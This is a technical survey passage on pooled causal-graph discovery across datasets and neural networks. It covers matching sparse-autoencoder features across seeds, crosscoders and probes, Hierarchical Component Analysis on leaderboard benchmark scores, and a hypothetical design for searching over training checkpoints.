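When there are few variables, interventions can replace the graph search. For example, with 300 prompts and 64 features spread over several layers, overwriting each feature once per prompt takes 19,200 runs and gives its total effect on every later feature. Testing the direct effect for every pair takes at most 2,016 × 300, or about 600,000 runs, which is manageable for a model the size of GPT-2 Medium. The analyst then doesn't need to assume faithfulness or penalize extra edges. Hidden common causes can't create a false effect, because the analyst sets each feature's value without regard to them.

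Testing a full set of SAE features takes far more runs. In GPT-2 small, about 360,000 features have a later layer to affect, so overwriting each one on all 8,551 sentences would take about 3 billion runs. Larger models have more features, and each run is slower. A search on ordinary activations can first reduce the candidates to a few hundred edges, and interventions can then test which of them are real. The interventions won't recover true edges that the search missed, and missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on InterpBench. The edges are also confirmed only for the kinds of prompt tested, since a network may use different mechanisms on other inputs.

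## What counts as the same variable in two datasets or two networks

A pooled search assumes that each column means the same thing in every dataset. With brain scans and patient records, the usual difficulty is that some datasets lack a column that others have. Neural networks are harder because their internal units have no names that could be used to match variables between two networks.

### Missing columns

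In the rhyming study from *Six problems*, four of the 13 people lacked activity in at least one of the 11 brain regions. Ramsey, Hanson and colleagues adapted IMaGES for such cases and conjectured, but did not prove, that this version still converges to the right answer with enough data.

The conjecture is plausible because each step of GES is in effect an independence test, which can use data from anyone whose table has all the variables involved. Suppose region H drives both X and Y, and some tables lack H. In those tables X and Y are correlated, which supports a false edge between them. But once H is in the graph as a parent of Y, the search can test that edge only on people with all three regions, and in their data X and Y are independent given H, so the false edge stays out or the backward phase removes it. This argument holds only if some people have complete tables.

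Sometimes no single dataset has all the variables. Suppose one clinic records sleep and pain, another records pain and mood, and each finds a correlation between its two variables. Even if there are no hidden common causes, 16 of the 25 DAGs on three variables fit these results. Sleep and mood are independent in one of the 16, the collider sleep → pain ← mood, and dependent in the rest. If both correlations are 0.5, the correlation between sleep and mood could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

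An independence is much more informative. If the second clinic finds that pain and mood are unrelated, only three DAGs remain: sleep → pain, pain → sleep, and pain → sleep ← mood. Sleep doesn't affect mood in any of them, because if it did, pain would be related to mood through sleep. The two clinics have thus ruled out an effect of sleep on mood, even though nobody measured the two together. Under faithfulness, this holds even if there are hidden common causes.

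*Integrating locally learned causal structures with overlapping variables* (Tillman, Danks and Glymour) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, Integration of Overlapping Networks (ION). ION takes a graph learned from each dataset and finds every graph over the combined variables that agrees with all of them. With finite samples, the separate graphs often contradict one another about the variables they share. *Learning equivalence classes of acyclic models with latent and selection variables* (Tillman and Spirtes, 2011) addressed this with Integration of Overlapping Datasets (IOD), which works from the datasets directly. *ION-C* (Nair, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) solved ION's original problem more efficiently.

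*Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets* (Triantafillou and Tsamardinos, 2014) presents COmbINE, which also handles datasets with different interventions. COmbINE converts each dependence or independence into a constraint on the paths in the graph, and a logic solver looks for graphs that satisfy the constraints. The output shows which parts of the graph are the same in every solution and which vary. The paper applies COmbINE to four datasets of protein measurements from cells under three interventions. According to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016), a related framework called INCA goes further and predicts how strongly two variables depend on each other when no dataset contains both.

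### A method that uses traces of missing variables

A variable missing from one dataset can be a hidden common cause there. *I-CAM-UV* (Suzuki, Kanamori and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses evidence of such variables. It assumes that all the datasets share a graph, though the mechanisms may differ, and that each variable is a sum of nonlinear functions of its parents plus noise. An existing algorithm first searches each dataset separately. It draws an arrow where it can identify a direct effect, and marks a pair of variables if an unrecorded variable prevents it from doing so. I-CAM-UV then lists every DAG over the variables from all the datasets that would produce these arrows and marks.

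In one of their examples, the first dataset contains A, C and D, and its graph is A → C → D. The second contains A, B and D. The search marks the pairs A–D and B–D, but not A–B. The mark on A–D is expected, because A affects D through the missing C. The mark on B–D means that B is connected to D through C, so there is an edge between B and C. If that edge ran from C to B, A would affect B through C, and the search would have marked A–B as well. The edge must therefore be B → C, although no dataset contains both variables. In another example, the same reasoning establishes an edge between two variables but not its direction.

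The method allows for common causes hidden from some of the datasets. Its theorem guarantees that the true graph is among those listed if no cause is hidden from all the datasets and the separate searches make no errors. For real data, Suzuki and colleagues accept graphs that contradict a few of the marks. They cannot correct a false arrow from the first stage, because the second stage keeps every arrow. The number of combinations also triples with each undecided pair, which can have an arrow in either direction or no edge, so 10 undecided pairs give 59,049 combinations before the search rules any out.

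### Units without names

All of these methods rely on column names to identify the variables that the datasets share. The units of a neural network have only numbers, and the numbers are arbitrary. If a layer computes h = σ(W x) and passes V h to the next layer, and P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

(V Pᵀ) σ(P W x) = V σ(W x).

Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer with ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces. Unit 7 in one run therefore has no particular relationship to unit 7 in a run from another seed. Within a single run, unit 7 keeps its place across checkpoints, although its meaning may change.

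Pooling units by number would produce a dense and meaningless graph. Suppose ten networks each have ten units and five edges, all with correlations of 0.5, but the units are numbered in unrelated orders. About 31 of the 45 pairs of unit numbers would then have an edge in at least one network. With 1,000 rows per network, an edge needs to be in only 2.4% of the datasets to enter the IMaGES graph, so the search would tend to add all 31.

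SAE features have the same symmetry. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that reordering an SAE's features changes only their indices. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same network therefore requires matching their features first.

### Matching by direction

Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the network's activations. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Pairing the most similar features first can give a lower total. Suppose feature A₁ has similarities of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.85 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. Pairing A₁ with B₁ first leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂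 and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.65.

In practice the choice of matching method matters little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the Hungarian algorithm with taking each feature's nearest neighbour, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

The algorithm gives every feature a partner, even if nothing in the other SAE resembles it, so a match also needs a minimum similarity. Paulo and Belrose matched the features twice, once by their decoder vectors and once by their encoder vectors, which determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

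By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. The two SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

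Smaller dictionaries are more stable. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an SAE with only 15 features on the average activations of whole sentences, so that each would represent a kind of reasoning step. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared seeds at three dictionary sizes on Gemini embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts). Both used the 0.7 threshold, but Peng and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, which makes a match easier.

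| Source | Network | Features in the SAE | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

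Size may not explain the whole decline, because the largest of the three Gemini SAEs also had more features active at once (64, compared with 32 in the others). In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

### Are the unmatched features real?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features that the network "truly" uses. But not all of the unmatched features were noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the feature would be active. Its closest match in the other SAE was an unrelated feature for word fragments.

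Peng and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which a single true set of features exists and each SAE finds as many of the most common ones as its size allows. They prove a version of this under idealised conditions, including an SAE whose error is close to the best possible. Their data fit it reasonably well. The share of matched features fell as the SAEs grew, but their number rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. About 73% of the features in the SAE with 4,096 features also had a match in every larger one. This doesn't prove that the disputed features, which are the rare, unmatched ones, belong to a unique set too.

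Both accounts suggest building a causal graph from features that recur. Finding them may not require training several SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* predicted stability from six statistics of a single training run. The prediction ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time.

Another option is to treat a group of features as one variable, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that groups can recur even when their members do not. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with two perpendicular directions, and another uses the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees within that plane. Each direction in the second SAE has a similarity of 0.71 with both directions in the first, so no one-to-one match is meaningful, but the plane is the same. To use such groups, a search would need a score that works for variables with several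 dimensions.

All these rates are for two SAEs trained on the same network. Two different networks have unrelated activation spaces, so comparing feature directions is meaningless, and we have to compare when the features are active instead. Peng and colleagues did this for Gemini and a Llama-based embedding model on 89 million texts. Of the 131,072 features in each SAE, about 11,000 (roughly 8%) had a partner in the other SAE whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.7 or above. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised this to 27,000. The two networks had different architectures and training data, so networks that differ only in their random seeds may well share more features.

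### Whether matched features have the same effects

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore tested whether matched features do the same thing in the network. Li used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five SAEs in each of three settings. For each of 2,560 matched pairs per setting, Li removed one feature's contribution, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. Removing the partner instead gave a change δ′. The pair passed if

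Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

with the sums taken over 500 images. A partner with an effect in the same direction but half the size would just pass.

| Setting | Features active at once | Pairs that passed | Passed, among pairs with both similarities above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 70% | 89% |

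The matches are far better than chance, since no pair passed when Li shuffled the partners among the features or when the second SAE had random decoder directions. But even among the pairs that meet the usual threshold for both vectors, 11% to 41% have clearly different effects.

Li's formula for the same error at the layer where the features sit helps explain this. If c is the similarity of the decoder vectors, ρ the similarity of the two features' activity across the images, and r the ratio of their strengths, the error is

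1 + r² − 2rcρ.

For two features with identical activity, ρ and r are both 1, and the pair passes only if c is at least 0.875. At c = 0.7 the error is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 is too low to ensure that two features are interchangeable. Checking this error at the layer itself takes little compute and predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs.

A pooled causal search needs matched features to affect the same other features. Li measured only each feature's total effect on the output, and two features could have similar total effects through different intermediate features. Passing the test is good evidence that two columns mean the same thing, but it doesn't establish that they have the same edges.

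### What incomplete matching does to a graph

If 55% of features have a match, and matches are independent, the chance that all ten features in a ten-feature graph have one is 0.55¹⁰, or 0.25%. At a match rate of 93% it would be 48%, and at 30% about six in a million. Comparing an edge requires a match for the features at both ends, so at 55% about 14 of the graph's 45 pairs could be compared.

Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic if the analyst chooses common features. In Li's results, stability depends strongly on the feature. If the four comparisons with other seeds were independent trials, about 3% of the SigLIP features would pass all four, but 33% did. A graph built from such features would survive a change of seed much more often, but it would leave out whatever the unstable features represent.

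One could instead keep the unmatched features and treat them as missing columns. This makes sense for two SAEs trained on one network, because they record different aspects of the same activations. But if two networks have ten features each and share five, there are 25 pairs of features that never appear together in a table. Each pair could have an edge in either direction or no edge, which gives about 850 billion combinations to consider. For two different networks, the approach also assumes that the unmatched features exist in both, which is doubtful. A brain region without reliable activity in a task is still in the brain, but a feature without a match may not exist in the other network, in which case there is no common graph over all 15 features to find.

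Matching can also make graphs look more alike than they are. If an analyst pairs features partly by their connections to other features, the matching itself will make those connections agree. Matching by direction or activity is safer, especially if the analyst matches on one set of inputs and searches for the graphs on another. Li's shuffled control is also useful here, because if the graphs still agree after the analyst shuffles the partners, the agreement doesn't depend on the features' meanings.

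### One dictionary for several networks

A crosscoder avoids matching by training a single dictionary on several networks at once. For two networks with activations h₁ and h₂ on the same input, it computes one list of features and reconstructs both networks from it:

z = σ(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + b), ĥ₁ = D₁z + b₁, ĥ₂ = D₂z + b₂.

Feature 7 is then the same entry of z for both networks, with its own direction in each. If the direction is close to zero in one network, the feature belongs mainly to the other. Venhoff and colleagues report that researchers have used this to compare chat models with their base models and find features specific to the chat models. Li describes a similar SAE, trained jointly on several vision models, whose concepts align "by construction".

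That is also the method's weakness for causal discovery. Each input has only one value of z, so a table of z is identical for both networks. A pooled search would receive the same dataset twice and find perfect agreement, even if the networks worked quite differently. To get two tables, the analyst has to compute the features from each network's activations alone, which the encoder wasn't trained to do. Training also favours shared features, because when the number of active features is limited, one feature that roughly fits both networks uses less of the limit than two that fit exactly. The crosscoder can therefore merge features that are merely similar.

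Venhoff and colleagues also object that crosscoders assume linear features can describe the difference between two models. They studied nine pairs of a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it to reason at length. For each kind of reasoning step they found in the thinking model, they trained a direction in the base model to produce the same behaviour. They then used the thinking model to determine when to apply each direction. On mathematics problems, this closed about 76% of the gap between the two models when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

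The same procedure found usable counterparts in some pairs of models and mostly failed in others. The directions were trained to reproduce the thinking model's output, so some agreement was built in. But the test used new problems, and the failures show that training alone did not guarantee success.

### Variables defined by labels or behaviour

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property, such as whether a text mentions hunger, from a network's activations. Training a probe for the same label in every network gives each network's dataset a column with the same name. Treating these columns as the same variable assumes that every network represents the property and that each probe detects that representation rather than something correlated with the property.

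Probes can make networks appear to share an edge because the probes' labels are correlated. Suppose the labels for hunger and eating have a correlation of 0.5 across the prompts, and each probe's output has a correlation of 0.9 with its label. If the probes' errors are unrelated, their outputs have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.41 in every network. With 1,000 prompts, an edge between them improves the fit by about 179, which exceeds the penalty of 6.9, so IMaGES adds the edge even if no network uses one property to compute the other. Running the search on the labels alone would reveal the problem, because it would return the same edge. Choosing prompts in which the labels vary independently would remove the problem.

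Behavioural measurements, such as whether a model answers a question correctly, require no access to the activations and no matching, because every model gets the same question. But that question may measure different abilities in different models. One model might multiply two numbers by calculating, while another recalls the answer from its training data. Shared features of the tests can also produce the same edge in every dataset. If two tests use a multiple-choice format that some models handle badly, their scores will be correlated even if they are meant to measure unrelated abilities. The same happens if a single general ability raises all the scores.

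## Pooling across models and checkpoints

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) looks for one causal graph shared by several datasets of test scores. Each dataset covers models fine-tuned from the same base model, and each row contains one model's scores on several tests. The graph's nodes are capabilities, which the method infers from these scores without using activations. An arrow from one capability to another means that fine-tuning which improves the first also improves the second. The arrows don't show how a network computes its answers.

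### Test scores as data

The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models on six tests. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and MATH Lvl 5 consists of hard mathematics problems. BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro test reasoning and knowledge. Jin and colleagues could identify the base of 3,360 models, mostly from the models' names.

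They separate the models by base because the base is a common cause of all the scores. A fine-tune of a strong base tends to do well on every test, so the scores would be correlated even if fine-tuning gains in one capability never carried over to another. Across the whole leaderboard, three weighted sums of the six scores account for 97% of the variance. The scores for fine-tunes of five common bases vary in nearly the same three directions, while those for fine-tunes of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B vary in different ones. The main analysis uses four of those five bases, with over 150 models each.

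The study rests on two hypotheses. The first is that the scores x are one fixed linear mixture of a few hidden capabilities z, whatever the base:

x = G z.

This rules out the possibility that a test measures one ability in Llama models and a different one in Qwen models. The second hypothesis is that the capabilities follow a linear causal model,

z = Aₖ z + Ωₖ^½ ε,

where k is the base, Aₖ contains the weights of the arrows, and Ωₖ scales the sources ε. A source is the part of a capability that the other capabilities don't explain, and fine-tuning acts on it. The graph is the same for every base, but the weights may differ. This is the common-graph assumption, applied to variables that nobody has measured.

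### Hierarchical Component Analysis

Jin and colleagues call their algorithm Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA). To see how it works, suppose there are two tests and two capabilities, and each capability equals the score on one of the tests. The first capability affects the second with a weight of 0.5 in base A and 1.5 in base B.

1. **Independent component analysis (ICA).** In each base, ICA looks for weighted sums of the scores that are statistically independent of one another. It can find them only if the sources are not Gaussian. In base A it finds x₁ and x₂ − 0.5x₁, with the weights (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). In base B it finds (1, 0) and (−1.5, 1).
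2. **Row matching.** ICA returns these rows in no particular order, so HCA tries every way of lining them up across the bases. Three capabilities and four bases give 6⁴ = 1,296 ways. A capability with no causes among the others has the same row in every base, up to scale. Here that is (1, 0), so the first capability comes first in the causal order.
3. **Orthogonalisation.** HCA removes from each later row the part that lies along the earlier ones. Both (−0.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1) become (0, 1).
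4. **The shared matrix.** The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a matrix H that converts scores into capabilities, z = Hx. HCA then finds each base's weights by least squares.

In general, the ICA matrix of base k is Mₖ = PₖBₖH, where Pₖ is the unknown order of the rows and Bₖ contains the causal weights. Bₖ has only zeros above its diagonal because no capability affects an earlier one. With real data, the orthogonalised rows agree only roughly, so HCA takes the direction that fits them best. It keeps the arrangement with the lowest maximum inexactness coefficient (MIC), which measures how much the recovered sources still mix in the worst base. An MIC of zero means the sources are fully separate.

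IMaGES can handle effects that differ in strength between datasets, but HCA requires them to differ. If the weight in the example were 0.5 in both bases, both rows would be the same in each base. Either capability could then come first, and a model with no arrow would fit equally well. The proof that HCA works also requires at least as many bases as capabilities.

Even perfect data leave the capabilities partly undetermined, because one can replace the second capability with z₂ + c z₁ for any number c, which adds c to the arrow's weight in every base. With c = 1, the weights of 0.5 and 1.5 become 1.5 and 2.5, and with c = −0.5 they become 0 and 1. The data therefore determine how much the weight differs between bases, but not the weight itself. Jin and colleagues resolve this by choosing, for each capability, the version that best tracks a single test. HCA also draws an arrow from every capability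 to every later one without checking each arrow, so its findings are the capabilities and their order.

### The three capabilities

HCA found three factors in order, which Jin and colleagues interpret as general ability, instruction following and mathematics. The first factor mostly combines BBH and MMLU-Pro, the second tracks IFEval, and the third is almost identical to the MATH score. The table shows the weights of the arrows.

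| Arrow | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First → second | 2.76 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| First → third | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Second → third | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The MIC was 0.04, so in the worst base only about 4% of a recovered source's variance came from the other sources. This somewhat overstates how well the model fits, because Jin and colleagues tried different subsets of the five similar bases and dropped Qwen2-7B to get the best fit. The MIC also leaves out part of the mismatch between the model and the ICA results. A more direct measure gave an error of 16% to 23%, depending on the base.

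The name "instruction following" is also loose, because in the reported matrix the second factor gives IFEval a weight of 0.93 and MATH a weight of 0.77. The arrow from the second factor to the third therefore partly connects the MATH score to itself. The arrow's weight is easier to interpret as a prediction about scores. According to the reported matrices, fine-tuning that acts only on the second factor and raises IFEval by 10 points should raise MATH by about 3 points in Llama-3-8B and 11 in Qwen2.5-7B.

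### The fine-tuning test

Jin and colleagues ran an experiment that can test this prediction. They fine-tuned four base models on the IFEval prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measured all six scores again. The last column of the table is derived from their fitted graph and wasn't part of their comparison.

| Base | IFEval, before and after | MATH, before and after | Change in MATH | Change implied by the graph |
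|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12%, 50% | 5%, 5% | 0 | about +12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33%, 50% | 23%, 28% | +5 | about +19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36%, 55% | 29%, 32% | +3 | about +18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16%, 63% | 13%, 12% | −1 | not in the graph |

MATH scores improved only in the two Qwen models, and by much less than the graph implies. Jin and colleagues take the results as support for the arrow and note that the effect is larger for Qwen, which matches the fitted weights. But in Llama-3-8B, the MATH score did not improve despite a 38-point gain in instruction following.

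They also cite instruction-tuned models already on the leaderboard, whose MATH scores exceed those of their base models by 6 points for Llama-3-8B, 10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 26 for Qwen2.5-14B. They left out models specialised for mathematics, but general instruction tuning often includes some mathematics. A developer with good instruction data probably also has good mathematics data, which would raise both IFEval and MATH scores without either capability affecting the other. The developer's choice of data is therefore a hidden common cause, and controlling for the base model doesn't remove it. It would also explain why the graph, fitted to the leaderboard, overstates the effect of training on IFEval alone.

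Part of the gain in the Qwen models may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning. A correct answer in the wrong format can count as an error, and Jin and colleagues warn that a MATH score can rise just because a model follows instructions better.

### Changing the models in the analysis

To check the result, Jin and colleagues added two smaller bases, Qwen2.5-3B with 65 models and Llama-3.2-3B with 94. The second and third factors stayed much the same, but the first changed from general ability to a trade-off between general reasoning and the specialised skills that IFEval and MATH measure. In the bases they analysed, ICA finds one row for general reasoning and another for this trade-off. Both rows are similar enough across the bases for HCA to treat either as the capability with no causes, and which one it picks depends on small errors. Jin and colleagues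 write that it is hard to argue which choice makes more sense.

They consider the arrow from instruction following to mathematics stable because it appears in both analyses. Its weight barely changed for Qwen2.5-7B but fell by more than half for the two original Llama bases, to 0.12 and 0.14. In another check, they removed fine-tunes whose average score was below their base's. The MIC rose to 0.13, and the arrow's weight was no longer positive for every one of the four bases.

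A further analysis casts doubt on the idea that the order shows basic skills supporting advanced ones. When HCA was applied to three mathematics subjects from the older MMLU test, a factor close to college mathematics came first, and the factors for elementary and high-school mathematics came after it. Jin and colleagues call this counterintuitive. The study's firmest conclusion is that the effects of fine-tuning depend on the base model, and that gains in instruction following go together with gains in mathematics more in Qwen models than in Llama models.

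### One general factor or several

Other studies describe the same kind of data with a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component captured about half the variance, and only one other component could be distinguished, barely, from noise. This second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest because they were good at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics.

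These results are consistent with a causal chain. If general ability improves instruction following, which in turn improves mathematics, all three will be correlated and a single component will capture most of the variance. A hidden general factor that raises every score would produce the same pattern, and so would developers who work on everything at once. Epoch AI calls this last possibility the "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" one, where a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) likewise distinguishes a general factor that merely summarises correlations from one that causes them. In Krakauer's data, the main component's share of the variance on four tests fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models released from September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so the decline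 is uncertain.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard and favoured a general factor plus a separate factor for each test, with no connections among these factors. None of the six was a causal chain, so the comparison doesn't rule out the graph that Jin and colleagues found. The two structures predict different results, though. If IFEval has its own separate factor, training on IFEval should leave MATH unchanged. That happened in Llama-3-8B and, within a point, in Gemma-2-9B, but the Qwen results fit the chain better.

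The general factor may largely reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 19 parts of BBH and found a factor that explained 72% of the shared variance and correlated with the number of parameters. When Kearns used a model in which size affects capabilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. The S-shaped curve alone produced nearly the same three factors, so the change was mostly due to the curve, not size. This matters for HCA, which assumes that scores are linear functions of capabilities.

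Size can't be the whole explanation, because Jin and colleagues also found a dominant component among fine-tunes of a single base, which are all roughly the same size. It explained 63% to 78% of the variance in the four bases of the main analysis. Studies agree more on the number of main factors than on what they mean. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also found three, in the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions, but labelled them quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. Its questions came from other tests, including GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. When Jin and colleagues applied HCA to a similar older set of tests, they also found a factor for truthfulness and one for mathematics. The meaning of the factors therefore depends heavily on which tests researchers choose.

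A more basic criticism is that the models are not a proper sample. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a few base models, so treating each as an independent row exaggerates the precision of the results. In an earlier study that Kearns describes, removing redundant entries left 591 of 3,862 models. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population changes quickly. Separating the models by base only partly solves the duplication problem, since two merges of the same fine-tunes are still near-copies. Clusters of near-copies could distort the results of ICA in particular, because it relies on the shape of the distribution.

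### Joint searches on activations

No published study appears to have run IMaGES, or any other joint causal search, on activations from several checkpoints or seeds. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* does look for causal variables in a language model's activations. It represents these variables as directions that one must change to get a different behaviour.

The closest match is an experiment that pools genres of text. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) had language models write news stories, fairy tales and plain texts, each with a background, a condition and an ending. They then recorded another model's last hidden states on these texts, giving one dataset per genre. Like HCA, their algorithm, CREATOR, assumes that the datasets share a graph and a linear mixture, but CREATOR can also remove arrows.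 Chen, Liu and Wang expected the background to affect the condition and the ending, and the condition to affect the ending.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search separately for six language models. CREATOR found 15 of the 18 expected arrows and the complete graph in three models, while an earlier method by Jin and Syrgkanis found 8 arrows. The test is a weak check for false arrows because the expected graph joins every pair. A method that never removed an arrow would get a perfect score if it had the order right. The expected graph also describes how stories work, so recovering it doesn't show that one part of a network acts on another. Chen and colleagues present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

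### A constructed design for checkpoints

The following example is a hypothetical design for a pooled search over 20 checkpoints from one training run of a small transformer.

**Variables.** For each of four layers, the analyst trains one sparse autoencoder on activations mixed from all 20 checkpoints and picks 100 features. Each feature then has the same direction in every checkpoint, so the analyst doesn't have to match features between separately trained autoencoders. The analyst computes the feature values from each checkpoint's own activations, so each checkpoint gives a different table. The meaning of a direction can still change during training, and the analyst can check for this by comparing the prompts that activate it in early and late checkpoints.

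The analyst runs 1,000 prompts through every checkpoint and records each feature at the last token. Using one token per prompt keeps the rows independent within a checkpoint. If a feature is never active at an early checkpoint, its column is constant and the Gaussian score fails, so the analyst treats the feature as missing there.

The analyst searches for a graph using the averaged score of IMaGES and allows only arrows from earlier layers to later ones, which leaves 60,000 possible arrows. With 1,000 rows per table, the penalty for each arrow is 6.9.

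Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.3 at the last two of 20 checkpoints and none before. The gain from an arrow between them is 94 at each of those two checkpoints, and the mean over all 20 is 9.4, so the arrow enters the common graph even though it is absent from the first 18. Plotting the gain against training time would show when the connection appeared.

**Interventions.** At several checkpoints, the analyst measures the direct effect behind each arrow by overwriting the feature it starts from. Testing all 60,000 pairs at every checkpoint with 200 prompts each would take 240 million runs, while testing 500 arrows from the search at five checkpoints takes 500,000. The analyst should also test a random sample of the pairs without an arrow, to estimate how many connections the search missed.

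The intervention data could also go back into a search such as GIES, the version of GES that handles interventions. At this scale it is simpler to keep the interventions as a separate check, since they then provide evidence that the search hasn't used.

### Why 20 checkpoints are not 20 samples

Averaging scores protects against chance correlations because one that appears in one dataset is unlikely to recur in the others. In the design above, the same chance correlation can recur at every checkpoint. If two unrelated features happen to be active together on a few of the 1,000 prompts, they will probably be active together on the same prompts at the next checkpoint, because its weights are almost the same.

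A rough formula shows the cost. For two unrelated features, the gain is about the square of a random error in the estimated correlation, measured in standard errors. If these errors have a correlation of ρ between any two of m checkpoints, the mean gain varies as much as it would with

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

independent datasets.

| Correlation between the errors, ρ | What 20 checkpoints are worth |
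|---|---|
| 0 | 20 datasets |
| 0.2 | 11 datasets |
| 0.5 | 3.5 datasets |
| 0.9 | 1.2 datasets |

With 1,000 prompts, a search of one dataset joins two unrelated features about 0.9% of the time, which would give about 500 false arrows among 60,000 possible ones. Pooling 20 independent datasets would remove practically all of these, but 20 near-identical checkpoints would leave the number almost unchanged. Fisher's method would do even worse on such checkpoints, because it would combine the same p-value of 0.10, repeated 20 times, into about 0.000005.

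Using different prompts at each checkpoint solves part of the problem. With 20,000 prompts divided among the checkpoints, the sampling errors are independent again. If new prompts are scarce, the analyst can resample the 1,000 prompts, use each resampled set at every checkpoint, and repeat the pooled search. An arrow that depends on a few prompts will often disappear. Resampling the rows of each checkpoint separately would hide the dependence.

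Testing each checkpoint on new prompts doesn't make the checkpoints independent, because later ones inherit their weights from earlier ones. A connection that arose early by an accident of the starting weights can persist to the end of training and so appear in every later checkpoint. The arrow is real in this network, but a network from another run might not have it. Twenty checkpoints from one run can therefore provide a lot of evidence about that network but little about networks from other runs.

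### Checkpoints, seeds and fine-tunes

The best source of datasets depends on what the common graph is supposed to describe.

| Source | Are the variables the same? | How independent are the datasets? | What would a common graph describe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Directions carry over, but meanings may drift | Weakly, since each inherits its weights from the one before | What persists during this run |
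| Seeds | Only after matching | Fully, if the prompts also differ | What this architecture and training data tend to produce |
| Fine-tunes of one base | Mostly inherited from the base | Partly, since they share the base's weights | What survives further training of this base |

Networks trained from different seeds are the best source for general claims, but each one needs a complete training run, and its features must be matched to those of the others. *Convergent Learning* (2015) matched units across image networks by correlating their activations on the same images. Poor matching would make graphs from different seeds look less alike than they are. Graphs from checkpoints of a single run look more alike than graphs from separate runs would, because each checkpoint inherits weights from earlier ones.

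Fine-tunes are plentiful and easy to obtain. In a search for a causal graph over activations, each fine-tune would be a dataset with one row per prompt, whereas in the study by Jin and colleagues it is a single row. A connection shared by all fine-tunes of a base model may come from the base model, so its graph is the natural comparison. Compressed copies and merged models should be grouped with the models they came from and counted as one dataset.

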